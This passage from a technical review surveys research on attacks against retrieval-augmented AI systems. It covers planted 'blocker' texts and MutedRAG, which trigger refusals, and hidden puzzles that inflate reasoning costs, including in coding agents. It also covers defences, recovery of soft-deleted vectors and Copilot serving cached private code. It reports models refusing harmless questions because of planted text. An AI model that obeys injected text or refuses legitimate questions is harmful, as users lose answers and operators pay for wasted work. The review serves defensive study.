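Results for instructions vary widely, partly because of the kind of refusal the attacker asks for. In one set-up with Llama-2 7B, an instruction to say it lacked information worked for 90% of questions, but an instruction to say it could not give false information worked for 34%. The choice of refusal affected the search less.

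The success of model-written text depended heavily on which model wrote it. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus, the success rate fell by half on average. In the two published examples, Claude wrote a short factual description instead of a passage that would discourage an answer. GPT-4 sometimes declined to write the passage.

A blocker also takes one of the five places in the prompt, so it might do harm just by pushing out a useful document. Shafran and colleagues checked this by retrieving four genuine documents and no blocker. Llama-2 7B then lost 10% of its answers, Mistral 5% and Vicuna 7B none. When the planted document contained only the question, Llama-2 7B lost 17% to 20%, compared with 60% to 72% for the full blocker in the main test with the same documents and embedding model. Most of the effect therefore came from the blocker's second part, although Llama-2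 lost some answers without it.

Planting more blockers did not help. With three separately made blockers for the same question, the success rate on Llama-2 7B dropped from 66% to 46%. The researchers suspect that the blockers had conflicting effects on the model.

The search would be much harder to run against a live service. It took an average of 160 rounds with 32 new variants in each, or about 5,000 trial questions per blocker. In the laboratory, the researchers could change their own database and ask again at once. An outside attacker who tests one variant at a time has to wait for each to reach the index. If that took 74 seconds, the time of the quickest first attack in the Copilot test, 5,120 variants would take more than four days. If the index updated once a day, they would take 14 years. Index lag therefore hinders this search, although it helps an attacker whose deleted file still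 affects answers. An operator might also notice someone asking the same question thousands of times.

### Larger models and safer models

The attacker could avoid the wait by running the search on their own copy of the system and planting only the finished document. This requires a blocker made for one model to work on another, and few did. When Shafran and colleagues moved blockers between the six small models, the blockers jammed between 0% and 19% of questions. On eight larger or commercial models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, the rate was between 0% and 13%. These tests changed only the language model, but an attacker's copy would probably also have different documents and a different embedding model.

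The researchers also ran the search directly against three commercial models, using ten questions for each. They jammed three questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the test is too small to show whether larger models resist better. The researchers call their results on larger models inconclusive.

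The researchers found that models with better safety scores were easier to jam. DecodingTrust, a public benchmark of trustworthiness, ranked Llama-2 7B above Vicuna 7B and a version of Mistral 7B, and rated it the least likely of the three to produce toxic text, yet it was the easiest to jam. The researchers think this is because developers train models to refuse when an answer might do harm, and a blocker only has to trigger that refusal.

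The explanation is reasonable, but three models are too few to establish a correlation, and the Mistral model in the ranking was a modified version of the one attacked. Two other benchmarks, SALAD-Bench and ALERT, also ranked Llama-2 7B first for safety, but their rankings of the other models differed. A fourth benchmark rated Llama-2 7B less safe than competing models in some evaluations.

On Llama-2 7B, blockers aimed at a safety refusal jammed 63% to 72% of questions, compared with 58% to 65% for blockers aimed at "I don't know". The gap should be much larger if the model refused only to avoid harm. Instead, it seems to have refused on almost any grounds. Whatever the cause, a benchmark that rewards refusing dangerous requests doesn't measure how easily a model stops answering harmless ones.

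### Setting off the guardrail on purpose

In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) built an attack called MutedRAG around that reluctance. Developers give language models guardrails that make them decline requests for help with things such as weapons and crime. MutedRAG's planted text contains such a request, along with wording that steers the model towards it and away from the user's question. The model declines the request, as its developers intended, so the user sees only a refusal, even if they asked about a film.

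In this short chain, the injection plants a dangerous request, and the guardrail reacts only if the model takes it up. A model would still answer the user if it ignored the planted text, or if it could decline the planted request and still deal with the real one.

In MutedRAG, the attacker writes the planted text without seeing any replies, so the attack does not need thousands of trial questions. Suo and colleagues tested it on eight language models with over 13,000 questions from three collections, a far larger scale than the blocker study. They too left out questions that the clean system could not answer. With one planted text per question, the attack caused refusals for 65% to 97% of questions from HotpotQA, where answers require facts from more than one document, 25% to 69% from Natural Questions, and 25% to 65% from MS MARCO. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 79%, 25% and 25%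 respectively. Suo and colleagues suggest that more capable models keep closer to the user's question. They don't explain the higher rates on HotpotQA, but the clean system had failed on 43% of its questions, compared with 13% in the other collections, so the models may have been close to refusing anyway.

In a second version, the attacker knows the embedding model and can use one text against several questions. A program groups similar questions and adjusts the planted text so that the system will retrieve it for as many of the group as possible. The overall success rate *S* is then a product:

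*S* = *r* × *f*

Here *r* is the share of target questions for which the system retrieves a planted text, and *f* is the share of those questions that it refuses to answer. On MS MARCO, GPT-4 had *r* = 0.43 and *f* = 0.43, which gives *S* = 0.19.

The table uses the number of texts at Suo and colleagues' preferred grouping threshold. The share of questions reached follows from their reported success rates.

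| Collection | Target questions | Planted texts | Questions reached | Questions reached per text | GPT-4 refusals, share of all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 4,232 | 785 | 98% | 5.3 | 79% |
| Natural Questions | 2,995 | 1,468 | 68% | 1.4 | 30% |
| MS MARCO | 6,070 | 2,498 | 43% | 1.0 | 19% |

The attacker needed fewer texts than questions in every collection, as the study claims, but one text reached several questions only on HotpotQA, where many questions are similar. On MS MARCO, each text reached about one question, and many target questions were not reached. A company's assistant may be closer to the HotpotQA case if dozens of employees ask about the refund policy in similar words.

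### Evasive, late and costly answers

An attacker can also make an answer useless without causing an open refusal. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies "soft failures", in which the model responds but gives the user nothing she can use. A monitoring program that searches for phrases such as "I don't know" would miss many of these. Despite its title, *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) studies planted text that denies the correct answer in order to produce a wrong one, and it excludes attacks on availability.

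Slowdown attacks leave the answer correct but make it slower and more expensive to produce. They exploit reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Providers often hide these steps from the user but charge the application's operator for every token. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted an unrelated puzzle, along with a pretext for solving it, in text that a model read to answer a user's question. The model solved the puzzle in its hidden steps and then answered the question, usually without mentioning the puzzle.

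Puzzles that people find hard did not always make the models use the most reasoning tokens. Three models averaged about 21,000 tokens for a Sudoku but only about 9,000 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues think that long tasks with many small steps use the most tokens because the model can check each step, find a mistake and go back.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *CODE*, used contradictions instead of puzzles. Their planted passage contains several plausible statements about the same quantity and a rule about how many of them are true, but the evidence in the passage contradicts that rule. The model repeatedly tries to resolve the contradiction. They tested five commercial models on 200 questions from each of two collections, with one planted passage per question.

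The first four rows of the table come from Kumar and colleagues' tests with a general-purpose puzzle, and the last two come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | Questions | Reasoning tokens, clean | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times |
| o1 | SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times |
| GPT-5 | FreshQA | 560 | 3,610 | 6 times |
| GPT-5 | SQuAD | 150 | 2,940 | 20 times |
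| GPT-5.1 | HotpotQA | 447 | 3,376 | 8 times |
| Qwen-Plus | HotpotQA | 2,252 | 55,665 | 25 times |

The puzzle made o1 use roughly 7,000 extra tokens in both collections. The multiple is far larger on SQuAD only because o1 needed so few tokens for those questions without the attack. The absolute increase matters more to whoever pays. At the price of $10 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues quote for GPT-5, the attack on FreshQA added about three cents to each answer. An operator would barely notice this for one employee's question, but if an assistant consulted a popular web page containing the puzzle a million times, the attack would add about $30,000 to the bill.

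Better-tailored attacks make the model use more reasoning tokens. GPT-5 used 15,500 when Kumar and colleagues matched the puzzle to the page's subject and optimised it, but at least one in ten of its answers then contained some trace of the puzzle.

They also hid puzzles in files read by coding agents. Reasoning tokens rose to about 4 times the normal level in Codex (with GPT-5.4), 1.1 to 2.8 times in Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.5), and 10 to 13 times in OpenCode (with Kimi K2.6). The finished programs passed all their tests, so the delay and the bill would have been the developer's only signs of a problem.

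Newer models are still vulnerable. Under attack, GPT-5 used 3,600 reasoning tokens and the older o3-mini used 2,180, although both used about the same number on clean FreshQA pages. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 under attack, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, used 1,710.

Kumar and colleagues mostly inserted the puzzle directly into the text given to the model, so their question-answering results take successful retrieval as given. Zhang and colleagues instead ran an actual search, and the system retrieved the planted passage every time.

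Their claim that the attack leaves accuracy intact needs some caution, however. Accuracy rose under attack, from 72% to 81% for GPT-5.1 on HotpotQA, probably because the passage included the correct figure among its conflicting ones. If so, the attacker has to know the right answer in advance, and the passage helps the system find it.

A slow answer becomes a denied answer when the system reaches its time or token limit. Kumar and colleagues warn that users may then pay for incomplete or empty replies, but neither study reports how often this happens.

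### Defences against denial, and what they cost

Both refusal studies tested ways to stop their own attacks, with very different results.

| Defence | Blockers made by search | MutedRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Clear difference from genuine text | Detects most planted text |
| Rewording the question | 2–16% of rewordings jammed | Refusals rise from 95% to 97% |
| Raising *k* from 5 to 10 | Falls from 66% to 51% (Llama-2 7B) and from 39% to 26% (Vicuna 7B) | Refusals rise |
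| Removing exact duplicates | Not tested | No effect |
| Training against injection (SecAlign) | 5–20% | Not tested |

Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text. For a text of *n* tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ it is

PPL = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁) )

Ordinary prose has a low score and gibberish a high one. Shafran and colleagues found an average of 16 for genuine documents and 291 for blockers made by search. MutedRAG's planted texts also scored high because their two halves fit together badly. The filter takes little computation, since the operator can run it once when a document enters the index. But it misses blockers that are plainly worded instructions or text written by another language model, because these read like normal prose. The tests used encyclopaedia articles as the genuine text. A company's price lists and part numbers may score as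 high as blockers do, and neither study measured how many such files the filter would reject.

Rewording the question gives opposite results for blockers and MutedRAG because the two attacks depend on different things. The system still retrieved the blockers for most rewordings, but they seldom worked because the search had fitted their second part to one exact question. MutedRAG depends on the meaning of the dangerous request, which stays the same however the user phrases her own question. In the blocker study, 5% to 14% of rewordings also lost an answer that the clean system had given to the original question, although 6% to 10% gained one. An automatic rewording turned one question about the Hindu festival of Holi into Hindi, and the model then took it to be about Passover. Rewording every document instead of the question brought the jamming rate below 10%, but Shafran and colleagues consider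 this too expensive and too damaging to the documents for real use.

The effect of *k* probably differed because the experiments used different numbers of planted texts. As *k* grows, a single blocker is retrieved alongside more genuine documents. Suo and colleagues had planted texts for thousands of questions, so a longer list of results could also include texts meant for similar questions. They say only that their texts were good at both getting retrieved and causing refusals.

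Shafran and colleagues tested two methods of training a model against injected instructions, on 20 questions each. StruQ trains the model to give the proper answer even when the retrieved text contains an instruction. It reduced the success rate of injected instructions to claim a lack of information from 55% to 15% on Llama-3 8B and from 70% to 20% on Mistral 7B. On the older Llama 7B, the rate rose from 45% to 60%, although the researchers conclude that StruQ defeats instruction injection. Blockers made by search became more effective with StruQ in most comparisons. SecAlign, which also trains the model to avoid the answer the attacker wants, did better. It limited the success rate to 10% or less for injected instructions and 20% or less for blockers made by search. The researchers warn that a model trained this way may also ignore legitimate instructions.

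A filter could instead look for planted text that repeats the user's question, since the simplest version of each refusal attack uses such repetition to get its text retrieved. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, agree that this repetition makes planted text easy to filter, but they also designed an attack that avoids it by mixing hostile text with harmless text. Their attack aims to produce wrong answers, though it seems the same retrieval method could also be used to cause refusals. They found that filters which group retrieved texts and discard suspicious groups could weaken the attack, but only with a substantial loss of useful answers to questions that depend on retrieval.

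Three commercial and open detectors caught none of the slowdown attacks, according to Kumar and colleagues, because a puzzle is not harmful content. They then had GPT-4o remove everything irrelevant to the user's question. With a general-purpose puzzle, the model still used about six times as many reasoning tokens and answered no question correctly, so the filter had apparently removed the useful text and kept the puzzle. With a puzzle tailored to the page, the extra reasoning disappeared, but accuracy fell from 60% to 30% or 40% (the study gives both figures) because the puzzle was so entangled with the page that removing it also removed needed facts. An operator who installs such a filter to save money may therefore cause missing or wrong answers that the slowdown attack alone did not.

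Zhang and colleagues had more success with telling the model to be brief or to keep within a budget. On GPT-5.1, these instructions reduced the increase from nearly 8 times to between 2 and 4 times, with a small loss of accuracy. On DeepSeek-R1, they reduced it only from 21 times to between 8 and 15 times. Kumar and colleagues propose setting the budget from the user's question alone, because an attacker who controls only the retrieved text cannot change the question. They have not tested this proposal.

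### What the experiments leave out

The attackers in both refusal studies know which questions they want to suppress, and in the blocker study they know the exact wording. Real employees phrase their own questions, so the rewording test is a better guide to an open chat assistant than the main results. In that test, blockers made by search succeeded 2% to 16% of the time. The higher figures in the main results apply to systems with a fixed list of questions.

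The documents and the system also stay the same between when the attack is created and when it is used. In a company, a new policy document may displace the blocker, or the operator may change the language model. Shafran and colleagues' transfer results suggest that changing the model would disable most blockers made by search. Neither refusal study measures how long refusals continue after a planted text is deleted, so their results cannot be combined directly with measurements of index lag.

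All the refusal rates come from models released in 2023 and 2024. The slowdown experiments include much newer models, but a model that wastes tokens on a puzzle may still answer when it retrieves a blocker, so those experiments don't show how often newer models would refuse.

Apart from MutedRAG, the refusal experiments test only one step in a chain of attacks. They start with the document already in the database and stop when the answer fails to appear, so they don't cover what people do next, which could matter more. The manager who gets no answer about complaints might ask the employee directly. An administrator who receives enough reports of false refusals might loosen the content filter, and a later attack could then use text that the stricter filter would have stopped.

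## What survives deletion: measurements of indexes, caches and backups

In the Copilot test, deleted text kept affecting answers for at most about three minutes. Deletion can also leave traces that such a test would not detect, and the access an attacker needs depends on where those traces are stored.

| What remains | Example | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Content that searches still return | A file the index has not yet dropped | Permission to ask questions, and good timing |
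| Content that searches skip but storage still holds | A soft-deleted vector | Read access to the database's files |
| Copies in outside caches or backups | A search engine's copy of a web page; last month's backup | For a public cache, only the right question; for a backup, access to the place that holds it |
| Content derived from the deleted item | A summary or a saved answer | Permission to ask questions that retrieve the derived text |

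An injected instruction may draw on a summary that still repeats a deleted file, but it cannot read a vector that every search skips.

### Index lag in a database and in a product

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) measured index lag for two ways of storing 50,000 documents. In the first, an application updates a document's details in one table and then its vector in another, so a question that arrives between the two writes can get an outdated answer. This window averaged 3.54 milliseconds. In the second, the database makes both changes in a single transaction, which leaves no window.

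The paper also reports an average of 3.54 milliseconds for the whole write in the first design, so the window it measured may be the entire write. Both tables were in PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database. A company that keeps its vectors in a separate product would probably see a longer window.

The delays in the Copilot test were 12,000 to 52,000 times as long, mainly because a commercial product has more to do than write to a database. Its lag *L* has three parts:

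*L* = *d* + *p* + *w*

Here *d* is the time until the system notices the change, *p* is the time to process the file, and *w* is the time to write the result to the index. Budigi and Sirigiri measured only *w*. If a system checks its sources at a fixed interval *T* and changes happen at random moments, *d* averages *T*/2. The small test system that checked every two seconds had an average lag of 0.9 seconds, which fits this estimate.

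With a daily check, *d* averages 12 hours, so a few milliseconds of writing time make no difference. If people asked two relevant questions an hour, they would ask an average of 24 before a deletion took effect. At that rate, with a lag of 3.54 milliseconds, a question would arrive before the deletion took effect for about one deletion in 500,000.

A system can also miss deletions even if it detects edits. If it requests only the files that have changed since its last visit, the results won't include deleted files. To detect deletions, it has to compare complete lists of files or rely on soft deletion at the source. An operator can shorten the delay before a deletion reaches the index by having the source send a notice of each one, with an occasional full comparison to catch lost notices. Moving the vectors into the same database as the documents helps only if the documents are already stored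 there, and a company's SharePoint files are not.

Budigi and Sirigiri also report that their first design leaked another customer's documents in two of 1,000 queries (0.2%) when they simulated a faulty permission filter. They do not describe the fault, and a different one would have given a different rate, so the figure does not estimate how often real services leak. The combined database leaked nothing, which they attribute to filtering inside the database. However, the query they print identifies the customer in an ordinary condition, which a developer could forget as easily as a filter in the application.

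Budigi works at Walmart Global Tech and Sirigiri at AWS, which sells hosted PostgreSQL among many other databases. In their draft paper, they argue for PostgreSQL over specialised vector databases in most company systems. The paper has no statement of interests.

### Why databases keep deleted vectors

Comparing a question with every vector takes too long in a large collection, so many vector databases use an HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) index, a graph that links each vector to some of its nearest neighbours. A search starts at one vector and follows links to vectors closer to the question until it finds nothing closer. Erasing a vector would also cut the paths that run through it. Soft deletion keeps the vector in the graph so that searches can still pass through it, and removes it only from the results.

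*How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui, 2025) compares soft deletion, which marks a vector as deleted but leaves it in the graph, with erasing the vector and its links, and with rebuilding the whole graph from the remaining data. Searches performed best after a rebuild. Soft deletion was the fastest method, but searches performed worst after it and deteriorated further with each round of updates. In the extreme case, a search finds only soft-deleted vectors, discards them all and returns nothing. *ANNLib* (2026) also reports a steep loss of accuracy when a system marks more and more vectors as deleted without cleaning up the index. Mass deletion can therefore leave a RAG system unable to answer questions about documents that nobody deleted.

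Searches also still process soft-deleted vectors. In *Beyond Output Filtering*, Culatana and Li (2026) marked 70% of the vectors as deleted in an index of about 114,500 that used FAISS, a popular search library. With FAISS's own filter on, a search made exactly as many comparisons as with no filter. In each of the 100 queries they examined, the search compared the question with at least one deleted vector but never returned one. They conclude that the person asking learns nothing from this, but that an operator who has promised to stop processing someone's data is still processing it.

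Most designs eventually clean up after deletions. *MERIT* (2026) describes systems that leave a deleted vector's links in place until a later batch clean-up. In *Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, Hua et al. (2025) repaired the graph after deletions in 6.8% of the time a full rebuild took, with almost the same search quality. Yamashita and colleagues suggest soft deletion until accuracy is about to fall below a chosen limit, and then a rebuild. In one test, they set the limit at the best match appearing in the top ten for 84% of questions. Each update replaced a fifth of the vectors, and they could put off the rebuild for only one update.

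These schedules are designed to protect search quality, and an index with few deletions may return good results for months without a clean-up. An operator who must erase personal data by a deadline therefore also needs a schedule based on that deadline.

### Turning a stored vector back into text

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) asked what someone who copied a database's files could learn from its soft-deleted vectors. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia extracts into each of three systems and deleted 500.

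The evidence is strongest for ChromaDB, an open-source vector database. Its normal interface returned nothing for the deleted records, but the researchers read all 500 vectors through the underlying index library and found them practically unchanged. The FAISS index they used has no delete function, so they chose 500 vectors to treat as deleted. They could not read the files of the third system, Weaviate, but its database grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, and they inferred from this that the vectors remained. The growth fits soft deletion, but it doesn't show how long the vectors stay, since a later clean-up might remove them.

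The program Vec2Text can often turn a stolen vector into an approximation of the original text. It begins with a guess, computes the guess's vector and compares it with the stolen one. A trained model then rewrites the guess to bring the two vectors closer, and the process repeats. One round took 31 milliseconds per record and gave 98% of the final quality. At that speed, a single graphics card could process a million records in under nine hours.

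The researchers scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original's wording reappears in the same order, from 0 to 1.

| Deleted text | Records | ROUGE-L | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia extracts | 500 | 0.207 | Not reported |
| Wikipedia biographies of living people | 98 | 0.185 | 25.5% of names, 46.4% of places |
| Invented clinical records | 1,000 | 0.085 | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no dates of birth |
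| Real intensive-care notes | 100 | About 0.005 | Not reported |

A score of about 0.073 is a better baseline than the zero that the researchers report for encrypted vectors. Vec2Text scored that much on the Wikipedia vectors even after the researchers added so much random noise that almost nothing of the original remained, because any fluent English shares some words with the original text. The Wikipedia results are well above that level, but the score for the real clinical notes shows no useful recovery.

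Names are better evidence of recovery than overall wording. Vec2Text produced the correct patient surname for 49.9% of the invented records but for none of 200 random vectors, so the result can't be luck. Some biographical details might have come from similar live records, so the researchers picked the 50 deleted records with the most distinctive details. Vec2Text recovered something from nine of them.

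The researchers attribute the poor result on real notes to the corrector, which had been trained on Wikipedia-style text. After further training on medical text, the score rose to 0.077, and a wider search for wordings raised it to 0.232. This suggests the notes are not permanently safe. But the extra training included notes from the same collection, and the researchers report the higher score only for records they kept for the test, without explaining how they chose those records.

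The attacker also needs a corrector that suits the embedding model. Vec2Text scored only 0.020 on vectors from OpenAI's embedding model. The researchers say the attacker does not have to know which model the victim used, because the reconstructed text was close to the original when measured with three other models. That test shows that the texts were similar in meaning, not that Vec2Text could invert vectors from those other models.

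Recovering deleted data this way requires raw access to storage, which an insider, a badly configured cloud folder or a stolen backup might provide. A planted document doesn't provide that access, because the assistant searches through an interface that hides deleted records. To use a planted document in a chain, the attacker would need a second weakness, such as an assistant with a tool that can open the database's own files. The attacker would also need a way to send out enough data, since each vector in the study takes up about 3 kilobytes, six times as much as the 512 characters of text it represents.

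### Destroying the key

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting a user's vectors when that user asks for deletion, then destroying the key. Without the key, the data left on the disk looks like random noise, and Vec2Text recovered nothing from it. Encrypting 500 vectors took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 2.25 seconds to rebuild the index.

The method works only if the key can't be recovered. The researchers found that an ordinary delete command in SQLite, a common small database, leaves the key readable in unused parts of the file. They recommend keeping the key in separate security hardware or overwriting it before deletion. If a vector database stores the text of its chunks in SQLite, someone who copies the files may also be able to read deleted text without inverting any vectors.

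The researchers acknowledge that their method does not protect copies made before the encryption. Yet in their comparison of remedies, they give a full rebuild the same poor score as soft deletion because an attacker may have copied the files beforehand. An attacker with such a copy would defeat their method too. If the attacker arrives only after the deletion, a rebuild also protects the data, provided that the operator removes the old files.

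The encrypted vectors also stay in the graph until someone cleans it up, and searches in the test returned 90.4% of the correct results, down from 100%. An operator could encrypt the vectors immediately and rebuild later, to avoid leaving them readable on the disk until the rebuild.

### Whether a deleted record still shapes the results

*Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with *Ghost Vectors*, makes the stronger claim that people who can only ask the system questions can detect a deleted record's influence. The study first checked whether deletion worked. In 270 trials across five databases, the deleted record never appeared in the top 40 results afterwards.

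They then tested deletion on 500 invented personal records in ChromaDB. For each target record, they found a question for which it ranked first, averaged the vectors of the top five results, deleted the target and averaged the new top five. The distance between the two averages, which they call drift, had a median of 0.1522. When they instead deleted a similar record from outside the top five, the median was 0.0412. The researchers conclude that the deleted target leaves a lasting imprint on the graph.

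But the target was one of the original five. Call it *x*, and call the record that takes its place *n*₅. If the other four results stay the same, they cancel out:

drift = ‖(*x* + *n*₁ + … + *n*₄)/5 − (*n*₁ + … + *n*₅)/5‖ = ‖*x* − *n*₅‖/5

A drift of 0.1522 therefore means that *x* and *n*₅ are 0.761 apart, which for vectors of length 1 is a cosine similarity of about 0.71. A record and its replacement could plausibly be that similar, so the drift can be explained without an imprint. In the paper's worked example with three results, the swap accounts for the whole drift of 0.188.

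The control cannot rule this out. Deleting a record from outside the top five leaves the top five unchanged, so it should cause little or no drift even in a clean index. The comparison mostly shows that deleting a top-five record changes the results more than deleting a lower-ranked one.

When the researchers rebuilt the index from the surviving records alone, the drift was again 0.1522. It persisted because they still compared the new results with the old top five, which included the target. They take the drift as a sign that even a rebuild cannot undo the damage, but the rebuilt index never contained the target and so cannot hold a trace of it.

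They say that nobody can observe the results an index would have given if the record had never been there. That may be true of a company's live database, but in a laboratory it takes one more run. The researchers could build an index from the same records without the target, in the same order and with the same random settings, and ask the same questions. The residual influence would be

residual = ‖μ(after deletion) − μ(never inserted)‖

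where μ is the average of the top five vectors. Clean indexes can also differ slightly because HNSW involves chance, so only a residual larger than the usual difference between clean indexes would count as evidence. With 500 records it would probably be close to zero.

The control's drift of 0.0412 deserves more attention, because an exact search would return the same five records after that deletion. The graph may therefore have had a small effect on the results. The proposed repair is also puzzling, because it reportedly reduces the drift to 0.0012, which by the formula could happen only if a near-duplicate replaced the target. The researchers may have used a different comparison for that test, but they do not describe one.

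Even if the residual were large, an attacker would gain little, because he has to ask his question both before and after the deletion, and the first time, the system shows him the record. An exploratory test with Llama-3.1-8B showed a more practical risk. A question about a deleted patient retrieved other patients' records, and the model could give the wrong instructions. This would happen just as easily in an index that had never held the missing record. The remedy is to make the assistant check whose record it has found.

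### Copies in caches and backups

A document deleted from its owner's systems can remain available in someone else's. In 2024, the security company Lasso discovered that one of its code repositories, which it had briefly made public on GitHub by mistake, was still available through Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Copilot was answering from the web rather than from company files, and Microsoft's search engine Bing had saved the pages while they were public. ChatGPT, which also used Bing, sometimes returned the repository's name but none of its contents.

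According to Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025), the company listed repositories that organisations had made public at any point in 2024, selected those that GitHub no longer showed, and searched Bing for saved copies of their pages. It extracted data from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations. The saved pages contained more than 300 passwords, keys and access tokens, and the names of over 100 internal software packages.

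These totals describe Bing's cache. TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) presents them as the number of repositories with data accessible through Copilot, but Lasso describes collecting the pages from Bing and shows Copilot returning only a few examples. Amazon told TechCrunch that the issue did not affect it. Lasso removed its references to Amazon's cloud business on legal advice but stood by its research.

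Lasso reported the problem to Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft rated it low severity and called the caching acceptable, but stopped offering links to the saved pages. TechCrunch dates this change to December, while a press release from Lasso (2025) says Microsoft restricted public access to the cache in January.

Microsoft's fix closed the cached pages to human visitors, but Copilot could still reach them for a time. On 14 January 2025, after the fix, Lasso asked Copilot about a repository that GitHub no longer showed, and Copilot returned code from it. The repository had held a tool for bypassing the safeguards on Microsoft's own AI service, and Microsoft was suing the people behind the tool. Lasso sells AI security products and has an interest in such findings, and neither account establishes whether Copilot can still do this.

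Attackers can use leaked keys and package names as steps in a larger attack. A working key may give access to a company's systems, and Lasso says that some did. An attacker who knows the name of an internal package can publish a malicious one under the same name, which the company's tools may install by mistake. Deleting the cached page does not remove either risk once someone has read it. The owner also has to replace the keys, as Lasso advised the organisations it contacted.

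Backups are less exposed, since a stranger cannot query them, but they last longer. Chakraborttii and colleagues reconstructed text from a backup as well as from the live files. If an operator restores an index from before a deletion, searches will return the deleted document again, and its content can reappear in ordinary answers, unless the operator keeps a list of deletions and reapplies them before reopening the system. The list should identify records by number so that it does not become another copy of their contents.

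### Summaries that mix many sources

Some RAG systems build a graph of their documents' contents in addition to chunks and vectors. In this approach, called graph-based retrieval, a language model extracts the people, companies and other things each passage mentions, along with the relations between them. The graph helps the system answer questions whose evidence lies in several documents. Many such systems also have the model write a single description of each item from everything the documents say about it.

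Deletion is much harder when a model has merged several files into one text. Suppose a model combines three files about a supplier into one paragraph, and the owner then deletes one of the files. The system cannot remove only that file's contribution, because the model has mixed all three in the same sentences, so it has to rewrite the paragraph from the other two. Otherwise, the assistant may keep repeating information from the deleted file to anyone who asks about the supplier, even without index lag or an attacker.

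*LIGHTFOOT* (Allu, 2026) reviewed the code of 17 open-source systems of this kind. Five let users delete a document, but none had documentation or tests showing whether the result matched a graph built without that document. Allu, who works at the chatbot company Yellow.ai, built a system that requires an exact match. If *G*(*D*) is the graph built from a set of documents *D*, deleting the documents *B* from *G*(*A* ∪ *B*) must give *G*(*A*).

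Lightfoot records which passage each fact came from and never merges descriptions. Allu removed 1,140 passages from a collection of 11,402 and compared the resulting graph with a new one built from the remaining passages.

| System | Time to delete | Calls to a language model | Same as a new graph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightfoot | 14 seconds | 0 | Yes |
| HippoRAG 2 | 9 seconds | 0 | Yes, apart from rounding |
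| LightRAG | 3.7 hours | 2,187 | Not tested |
| fast-graphrag | Cannot delete | – | – |

LightRAG took so long because it rewrites the description of every item that a deleted passage mentions. None of the systems that could delete returned a deleted passage, so all of them would have passed a test that checked only retrieved passages.

HippoRAG 2 failed a harder test, in which Allu built a small collection of customer accounts with almost identical names and then deleted a quarter of the passages. The graph ended up with 565 fewer links than a newly built one, because HippoRAG 2 links each name to at most 100 similar names and did not replace links to deleted names with links to the next most similar ones. The missing links might make some surviving documents harder to find, but they do not expose any deleted text.

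To make deletion exact, Lightfoot gives up the merged descriptions that other systems use. Its answers were about as accurate as HippoRAG 2's, but Allu did not test questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are, and merged summaries are most useful for those questions. A system that needs these summaries can store a list of each summary's sources and withdraw the summary as soon as somebody deletes one of them, before the model has written a replacement.

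### What a deletion test should check

The easiest way to test deletion is with a harmless document that contains an invented name found nowhere else. The operator adds it, asks enough questions for it to reach the caches and summaries, deletes it, and keeps asking until the name stops appearing. This measures the full lag, including the wait for the next crawl. The operator should also ask from an account that has just lost access to the document, since permission changes may pass through different parts of the system.

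The operator then has to check places that questions to the system can't reach. Allu's list for Lightfoot includes saved extractions, vectors held in memory, logs of past queries and summaries that covered the document. The clean-up misses one optional cache in Lightfoot, which was switched off in the tests. Searching the files for the invented name will find leftover text but not leftover vectors, so the operator also needs to read the index directly, as Chakraborttii and colleagues did with ChromaDB. Checking again after the scheduled clean-up shows whether soft-deleted data has been removed from the disk.

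The best way to check that material derived from a document has been deleted is to compare the index with a new one built without that document. Allu built the new index from saved extractions, because rerunning the language model might have changed the wording of its output, and those changes would have looked like failed deletions. An outside auditor may not be able to rebuild a company's index. As a partial substitute, Culatana and Li offer a signed-off record of which vectors each sampled search compared, which the auditor can check against the list of deletions. This check catches an operator's mistakes but doesn't detect a forged record.

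## Laboratory experiments on spread and persistence

Deleting a planted file and rebuilding the index may not remove the file's effects, because people and assistants may have already used its contents in new material. A colleague may have saved a false figure from the file in a memo. The model may have copied an instruction from the file into an outgoing email or into the assistant's long-term memory, the notes it keeps between conversations.

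These routes depend on different things surviving, and they fail in different places.

| Route | What must survive | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact in new documents | The claim, in any wording | Nobody saves the answer, or someone corrects it |
| An instruction that gets itself copied | The instruction, complete enough to work again | The model garbles it, or a user deletes it from a draft |
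| An instruction in long-term memory | The instruction or its meaning, in one store | The assistant does not save it, or retrieves other entries instead |

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats persistence within a system and movement to other systems as separate stages of an attack.

A false claim can spread even if no instructions are copied with it, as Eve's sales figures would through Bob's memo. A model that ignores retrieved instructions would not stop it, and neither would a filter that detects them.

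### How far a false fact would spread

No controlled experiment seems to have followed a false fact through several rounds of saving and retrieval. A calculation from epidemiology can at least show what its spread depends on. Let *R* be the average number of new contaminated documents that each old one produces:

*R* = readers × share who save the answer × share of saved copies later retrieved × share of those reused

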